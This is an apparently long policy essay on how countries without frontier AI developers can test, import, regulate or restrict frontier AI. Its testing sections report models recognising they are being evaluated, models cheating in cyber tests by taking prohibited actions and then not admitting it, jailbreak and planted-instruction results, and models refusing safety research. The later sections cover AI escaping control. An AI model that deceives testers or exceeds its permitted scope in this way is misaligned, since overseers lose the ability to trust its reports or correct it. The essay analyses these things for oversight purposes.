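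The British government had the Zero Energy results before publication, and the Prime Minister had them before a speech on the need to keep people in control of AI. This early access strengthens national control, even though Britain still can't order OpenAI to stop the model.

Tests can also help governments make better use of an off switch they already have. When the Commerce Department blocked Fable 5, outsiders had only Anthropic's word that eight other models could produce the same exploit. If an independent institute had publicly repeated that comparison, it would have been easier to judge whether the order removed a danger or only made one product unavailable.

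### When a model notices the test

Models may behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody will get hurt or that somebody is watching. It is getting harder to hide from a model that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

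The direction of the error is not obvious. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, which would make it look safer than it is. Or it might attack freely because it thinks the targets are fictional, which would make it look more dangerous. If it recognises the test in a share *q* of runs, the measured rate of bad behaviour is

$$m = qa + (1-q)p$$

where *a* is the rate when it knows that it is in a test and *p* is the rate when it thinks the situation is real. The tester wants to know *p* but measures *m*.

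Astra attacked 29.2% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that it recognised the simulation half the time. Then *p* would be zero if it attacked only when it thought the targets were fictional, and 58% if it attacked only when it thought they were real. AISI names this awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. The July incident makes it harder to accept that models attack only targets they think are fictional, since models there attacked real ones, but AISI is not sure when those agents understood that the targets were real.

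In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it examined sometimes cheated in cyber tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, according to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026). Testers therefore need full records of what a model did, which an outsider with an ordinary account doesn't get.

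Clean results also need careful interpretation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) looked for signs that four frontier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. But two Claude models often refused to take part in the research, and a refusal gives less evidence of how a model would behave while doing the task. Even with full cooperation, 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, which would mean about 30,000 failures per million tasks.

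Testing is still useful, because a test that finds a dangerous ability shows that the ability exists, whether or not the model detected that it was being tested. Tests are much weaker evidence that a model will behave safely, and a government should be suspicious of anyone, including its own institute, who presents them as proof of that.

### Testing a rival's models

An institute that answers to a government may also serve that country's industry. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad and issued the Fable order. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the centre to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

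That September the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable than American ones and far easier to misuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Foreign buyers of American AI may have noticed that the same argument applied to them.

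The political motive doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a hospital choosing a model would want to know them. The motive's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. Testing for Communist Party talking points is reasonable, but an evaluator with no stake in the contest would look equally hard for American political slants. The findings can also matter differently to different users. After the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse what had happened, because the guardrails on American models got in the way and a model that refused less was more useful to the team.

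The best protection against a biased tester is the ability of others to repeat the test. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an institute in Seoul or Paris can check the American figures without asking the US or Chinese government. No one could repeat AISI's tests of Mythos Preview unless Anthropic agreed. Outsiders can therefore verify the politically loaded American evaluation of DeepSeek more easily than AISI's careful evaluation of Mythos Preview.

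A partial check already exists. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Separately, AISI estimated that two other Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Britain is an American ally and not a neutral judge, but AISI's report that Chinese models are catching up suggests that it is not simply promoting American industry.

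### Many small institutes or a few shared ones?

Suppose a strong institute has a 70% chance of finding a flaw and a weak one has a 20% chance. Five weak institutes working independently would have a 67% chance of finding it between them, slightly lower than the single strong one. Two strong institutes would have a 91% chance. These figures are invented, and they overstate the weak institutes' combined chance, because institutes that share tools and methods will often miss the same flaw.

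The practical arguments mostly favour concentrating evaluation in a few institutes too. Someone has to keep building harder tests as models beat the old ones, and it makes little sense for 20 governments to pay for that separately. Developers are more likely to give unreleased models to two or three bodies they trust than to every institute that asks. Each extra site that runs an unrestricted model also has to be secure, and AISI's July incident showed that even a rich institute can fail at this.

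A single shared institute would be a mistake, however. If it lost access to one developer's models, every country that relied on it would lose its independent view of them at once. Its host government could also delay an embarrassing result, and no one could contradict it. A sensible minimum for the most dangerous tests would be two or three well-funded institutes under different governments, each able to rerun the others' work. Partner countries would need more than a summary of the findings, because a state that can't question a British report, for example, has to trust Britain instead of the company.

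Small institutes would still have work that large ones are likely to do badly. A small institute knows its country's languages, laws and public services, and it can test the version of a model that a ministry has installed. A London team, for example, would be unlikely to ask a Taiwanese chatbot the date of National Day. These tests don't require a secret model or a large data centre, and the failures they look for can affect people long before a superintelligence could.

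## What should a country without a frontier developer do?

A country with a good testing institute knows more about the models it buys, but it still needs access to them, and it remains exposed to whatever the frontier developers build next. People who advise middle powers disagree about which of these problems is worse. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, mainly wants governments to import frontier AI on better terms, although he has also estimated what it would cost them to build it together. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and the campaign group ControlAI want middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Chatham House describes four less ambitious ways to live with American and Chinese dominance.

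### Importing frontier AI

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that a country's firms, ministries and security services need AI about as good as their rivals'. He thinks middle powers can't build it, because even their most ambitious projects aim for the computing capacity America had last year. He therefore proposes that governments sign long-term framework agreements with foreign developers. Under each agreement, the developer would supply the government directly and guarantee terms for the country's businesses, which now rely largely on open models or on standard contracts that a young company can change at any time.

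He thinks the protection should fit the threat. If a supplier might raise its prices, an agency needs software that lets it switch models. If a supplier might ration its service, perhaps because it wants the computing power for its own training runs, the country needs providers in several places and some data centres at home, since nobody can stockpile AI. To prepare for a complete cut-off, he would keep secure facilities for national-security work and a weaker model from a dependable ally. Mistral could provide that model for Europe.

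A fallback helps only if second-best AI is good enough. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that it usually is, and that getting factories and hospitals to use AI often matters more than having a slightly better model. If so, most countries could survive a cut-off. But Leicht argues for importing the best models on the grounds that small differences in capability may decide who wins a market or stops a cyberattack, and where he is right, the fallback won't be good enough.

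No agreement with Anthropic would have kept Fable running on 12 June, because the company didn't make the decision. Leicht (2026), writing in *The Moonshot* that weekend, conceded that no economic incentive "truly binds this sort of administration", though he still considers access deals the best option for now. Access can also come with political demands. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the United States used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. A country could end up giving up some of the rules it needs to oversee AI in exchange for access to it.

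Importing AI has advantages for human control because it doesn't add a frontier developer and it leaves the provider's filters and monitoring in place. Leicht's three threats all concern price and supply, but a government negotiating a national agreement could also ask for prompt incident reports and access for its testers. The danger is passive loss of control. A health service that adopts AI quickly and lets its old skills lapse may be unable to switch the system off, even if it has an excellent contract.

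Forethought, a research group, also advises middle powers against frontier development, but *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends more than securing access. It recommends that they keep their bargaining power by building factories, robots and semiconductors, then press for an American superintelligence that would refuse to crush them. They could start by demanding to see the specifications for how powerful AI in the US government should behave.

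That would protect weaker states by limiting what the American government could order its own AI to do. But an AI that refuses its owner's orders is also harder to correct, so everyone would have to trust it to refuse only the orders it should. Washington seems unlikely to agree, given that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over two contractual limits.

### The price of an allied laboratory

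*The Moonshot* is about what middle powers would have to do if importing AI failed. Leicht proposes that the EU, Canada and Australia build a frontier laboratory together, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
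| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Other computing power until those are ready | 25 |
| Energy | 3 |
| Power stations and grid improvements | 10 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Foreign AI agents to write code for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht presents these figures as informed guesses, and some are loose. For instance, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5–8 million a year he wants to pay them, four years' pay would come to less than $5 billion. That hardly affects the total, because more than half of it goes on chips and data centres. For comparison, the EU's current plan for AI "gigafactories" offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from investors, or about $35 billion in all, according to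 Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

The budget has no line for safety research, testing or monitoring. In the main text, safety is one of several government interests that the laboratory should respond to. Each country would appoint a "czar", a senior official with a team of experts, to represent those interests, but Leicht keeps the czars "entirely separate from the technical operations". Part of their job is to warn governments when they are getting in the way of progress, and he gives nobody the job of stopping a training run.

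This may be less damning than it looks, because the essay is about whether the project is affordable, and Leicht models the laboratory on the leading American ones, which employ safety researchers. But he expects political support to fade within a couple of years, so the managers would have good reason to put speed first. One per cent of the budget would be $5 billion, more than ten times what Britain's AISI would spend in four years at its current rate. Governments that wanted a safe laboratory could afford to reserve that much for safety in its founding agreement, which could also give an outside body the power to halt the laboratory's work.

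The project would also need American chips and coding agents, even though its purpose is to end dependence on the United States. It makes sense only if the American government stops sharing the country's best AI with allies, but then that government would have every reason to refuse the chips and coding agents too. Leicht's answer is to threaten to withhold European chipmaking machines and other supplies, and hope that Nvidia would then lobby for the project and American officials would dismiss it as harmless. He calls this highly risky and doesn't expect any government to try it.

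If it did work, members would share a laboratory that no outsider could cut off, a large gain in national control. Countries that paid for access without full voting rights would gain less, because they would have swapped one foreign supplier for another. The effect on human control is more doubtful. Members could inspect the laboratory and shut it down, but it would be a serious new competitor of the kind that raises the risk in the race models.

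### Bengio's version

Yoshua Bengio also wants democracies to build AI together, but he ties building to regulation. In a Montreal talk reported in *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone* (Hemmadi, 2025), he said that Canada was too small to have much influence alone. He wanted it to work with the EU and other allies on rules for developers and on safer AI systems, and said it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that they could no longer catch up. The rules would require companies to disclose their systems' capabilities and risks, and to have independent auditors or insurers assess them.

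His non-profit, LawZero, is developing an AI tool for research that could also act as a guardrail for other systems. Canada is investing C$150 million in his work, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). That is a tiny fraction of Leicht's $500 billion, but LawZero doesn't have to match the leaders' products to be useful.

Leicht considers LawZero a reasonable long shot, because a developer with far more chips would probably find any better method first. That is a strong objection if the aim is national control, since a country gains little independence from an idea that Americans can use better, but it matters much less for human control. If OpenAI copied a guardrail developed in Montreal, Canada would lose a commercial advantage, but everyone would be safer. For human control, the bigger doubts are whether a guardrail can reliably judge a system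 more capable than itself, and whether developers would use one that slowed them down.

### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI think a middle power's survival as an independent state is at stake. They reason from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that AI will automate most AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. The race then ends in one of three ways: one state becomes able to overpower all the others, powerful AI escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity, or a losing country attacks the leader and starts a major war.

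A middle power could ally itself with a superpower and hope for the best, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". For the ally to keep its independence, several things have to go right:

$$P = p_w \, p_c \, p_a \, p_r$$

Here $p_w$ is the chance that the patron wins the race, $p_c$ that it keeps control of its AI, $p_a$ that it avoids a major war, and $p_r$ that it then respects its ally's independence, each given that the earlier ones happen. If, for example, the first is 60% and the others are 80%, the ally would have only a 31% chance of keeping its independence, and it could do almost nothing to improve those odds.

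They therefore propose a binding agreement among middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research, members would jointly escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defense, as they would against an armed attack. Fixing these steps in advance would let a superpower know what to expect, and acting together would spread any retaliation across the members. As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying outside it, until even the superpowers preferred to join.

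In this strategy, national control and human control become the same goal. If superintelligence escaped human control, no state would remain independent, including the one that built it, so every country has a sovereign interest in preventing that. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely still has a reason to join, because a superintelligence under foreign control could leave it with just as little independence. The two goals call for different policies only if a state believes it could build and control a superintelligence itself, which few middle powers can believe.

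The argument depends heavily on its first assumption. If AI progress levels off before machines can do most AI research, no one may gain such an overwhelming lead, and a trade war with the United States would look like a terrible mistake. Even a government that accepts the reasoning would give up some freedom of action, because the coalition's rules would commit it to sanctions that its voters might oppose when the time came.

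### Could such a coalition form?

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia easily meet the economic threshold, but by a rough count they have only 9% of the world's people. To reach 20%, they would need India, or several countries as large as Brazil and Indonesia. Yet Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* describes a patchy response to Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's January appeal for middle powers to act together. It reports that India, Brazil and South Africa question Canada's claim to lead.

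Governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed. They want mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and talks about an international institution that could verify compliance. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatory countries have roughly 6% of the world's population.

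That week President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser who said that if Carney called for a pause today, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, because Canada would need more bargaining power before such a call could work.

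The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed halt would start with the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call both countries essential to any deal and admit that the political will for one does not exist. They also estimate that unless the halt applied everywhere, the next developer would probably catch up with the two superpowers within a couple of years. Middle powers may therefore be more useful in making a superpower agreement last than in forcing one.

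Coercion is also hard to time. Economic pressure would work best early, before the superpowers think superintelligence is close, but voters are unlikely to accept an embargo on the United States until the danger is obvious. Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that by then even complete isolation might not be enough. That would leave only force, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the coalition exists to prevent.

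### Four ways to manage dependence

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) assumes that middle powers will remain dependent on others and examines how they can choose their dependencies well.

A country can *specialise* in something that others need. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A country also has to keep what it builds. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain.

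A country can *align* with a superpower, as the Emirates did with Stargate. This is quick and gives access to the best systems, but the country may have to accept the superpower's rules, and it suffers if the relationship worsens.

A country without a frontier developer can share costs and pool bargaining power with its neighbours. The EU does this most, though small groups with similar interests, such as the Nordic countries, may find it easier to agree.

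Or it can *hedge* by combining suppliers, like Japan, which uses American cloud services and chips while funding Japanese-language models. Hedging takes skilled staff to make the parts work together, and it can make every supplier's government suspicious. The US State Department, for example, drafted a letter, described by Brookings, saying that the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It isn't clear whether the department ever sent the letter.

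These pathways suit a world in which AI matters a great deal but no country can use it to dominate the rest. Chatham House does not say which AGI scenario is most likely, which is the main weakness of its advice. If Conjecture and ControlAI are right about superintelligence, having three suppliers instead of one will not protect any country's independence. Otherwise, the four pathways are much more practical than an embargo.

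Some of this advice would also improve human control, though that is not its main purpose. Chatham House tells aligned countries to keep enough experts at home to monitor and evaluate foreign systems. A country that hedges can more easily switch off a model it distrusts, but it also has more models to watch.

| Strategy | Effect on national control | Effect on human control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
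| Import frontier AI | Steadier access, which Washington can still end | Keeps the provider's safeguards, but fast adoption can create dependence | Contracts don't bind the supplier's government |
| Build an allied laboratory | Large shared gain if it succeeds | Members can inspect and stop it, but it adds a frontier developer | It needs American chips when Washington is least willing to sell |
| Develop safer designs with allies | Small unless the models are competitive | Large gain if the designs work and leading developers use them | Nobody knows whether they will work at the frontier |
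| Prevent superintelligence | Protects long-term independence, but costs access and some freedom of action now | Largest gain if the superpowers comply | Too few countries may join in time |
| Specialise | More bargaining power | None unless the country uses that power to demand safeguards | Others may copy or buy the speciality |
| Align | Better access, with fewer choices of its own | Depends mostly on the patron's standards | The patron may change its mind |
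| Share | More influence, which members must agree how to use | Can support common rules and inspection | Disagreement and delay |
| Hedge | Easier to replace a supplier | Easier to stop one model, harder to monitor them all | High costs and suspicious partners |

A government could combine several of these options, for example by signing an import agreement, keeping a second supplier and helping to fund LawZero. But it can't sincerely campaign for a ban on frontier work while paying for a laboratory meant to match the frontier.

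### Preparation that pays off either way

Some capacities are worth having whichever strategy a government picks. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) judges international coordination on AI close to impossible at present and urges states and companies to prepare for a crisis. A country without a frontier developer can't stop a model that is attacking it, so it needs a contact at each developer who can, and who will answer the phone at night. It also needs an official with the authority to take a government website offline, and logs that show what happened. Little of this is expensive. Australia lost nine days after OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal, partly because nobody had arranged where such a warning should go.

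Countries can also warn one another. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share more information on AI security and to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between those two countries, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, is suited to secret information, but Kenya and South Africa, which signed the September call, are not members. An agent that found a flaw in a Canadian hospital's software might find the same one in Nairobi, so there is a good case for a wider system for sharing reports that needn't be secret.

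Protecting power grids, hospitals and payment systems helps against a hostile state, a runaway AI agent and a supplier that withdraws. In November 2026, Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a statement on relying too heavily on a few digital providers, while Norway announced that frontier AI safety would be its priority when it chairs their cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). A hospital could test its readiness for both problems by working for a day without its AI. Its managers would find out whether it could keep running if a supplier cut off access or if they had to stop a faulty model.

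A government that funds safety research gains experts who can read incident reports critically and tell ministers when a developer's assurance is unreliable, even though other countries also benefit from the research. These experts can do much of their research on open models, without a frontier model.

### Checking that others keep a promise

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the international body that Norway and Finland proposed in September to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). AI inspectors would need something to measure, such as the number of operations used in a training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$.

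A short calculation shows how these limits fit with their cap of 16 H100 chips on clusters outside monitored facilities. If $n$ chips each perform $r$ useful operations per second, a run of $C$ operations takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,r}$$

Sixteen chips, each performing roughly $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, would reach $10^{22}$ operations in about a week and $10^{24}$ in about two years. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would take much longer to carry out a banned run. Scher and colleagues would supplement inspections with intelligence on power use and reports from whistleblowers. They would also restrict some research, because better training methods could weaken the limits over time.

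Such a regime would also reduce national control. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took an estimated $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the proposed maximum. A country that hadn't yet trained a comparable sovereign model could no longer do so, although it could keep using existing models.

States without frontier developers can still help to design the checks, as Norway did for nuclear disarmament. Although Norway has no nuclear weapons, its laboratories worked with British ones from 2007 on ways to verify that a state had dismantled a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. AI inspectors face a similar problem, since they need to learn what a data centre is doing without stealing the model. Britain and Norway now plan to work together on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, covers computing infrastructure,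 AI security testing and international governance, though it doesn't mention verification.

### Spending a chokepoint once

Middle powers' strongest asset is their place in the chip supply chain. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory and materials that American companies can't easily replace. Advocates of nearly every strategy want to use this leverage, but for different purposes. An importer would trade it for guaranteed access to models, while Conjecture and ControlAI would use it to enforce limits on development. Leicht would use it to protect the allied laboratory, and he admits that countries could then no longer use it to secure access.

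Suppose that losing these supplies would cost the United States *L*, that guaranteeing access to its models would cost it *a*, and that accepting a limit on development would cost it *b*. If it weighs only these costs, it will meet both demands when

$$a + b < L$$

If *L* is 10, *a* is 4 and *b* is 8, the United States would give in to either demand on its own. But *a* and *b* add up to 12, which is more than *L*, so it would rather lose the supplies than meet both demands, and the middle powers would get nothing.

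The two demands also require opposite behaviour. A country that trades access to its machines for access to models has promised to keep delivering them, and they will help make the chips for the next frontier model. To enforce a limit, the country has to be ready to stop deliveries, which would break that promise.

A country might be able to bargain for a modest safety commitment as well as access. Reporting serious incidents and letting outsiders test models before release would burden American developers far less than halting their largest training runs, so *b* might be 2 instead of 8. These measures resemble what the September signatories want from companies, and they are probably the most that today's middle powers could get in the same bargain.

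Brookings advises against using the supply chain for pressure at all, since that would invite a confrontation. American rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Dutch government doesn't fully control where ASML's machines go. The threat also weakens over time, because each use of a chokepoint encourages customers to find alternatives.

Access to a large market creates the same dilemma. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to admit only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This could work well while several developers are competing for customers. But if hospitals in those countries already depend on one model, its developer knows that a ban would hurt the hospitals first.

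The Netherlands has more of this leverage than almost any other middle power. Its prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed the September call, which doesn't mention chips. If his government promises steady deliveries of ASML's machines in return for access to American models, it will have little left to bargain with when it wants a dangerous training run stopped.
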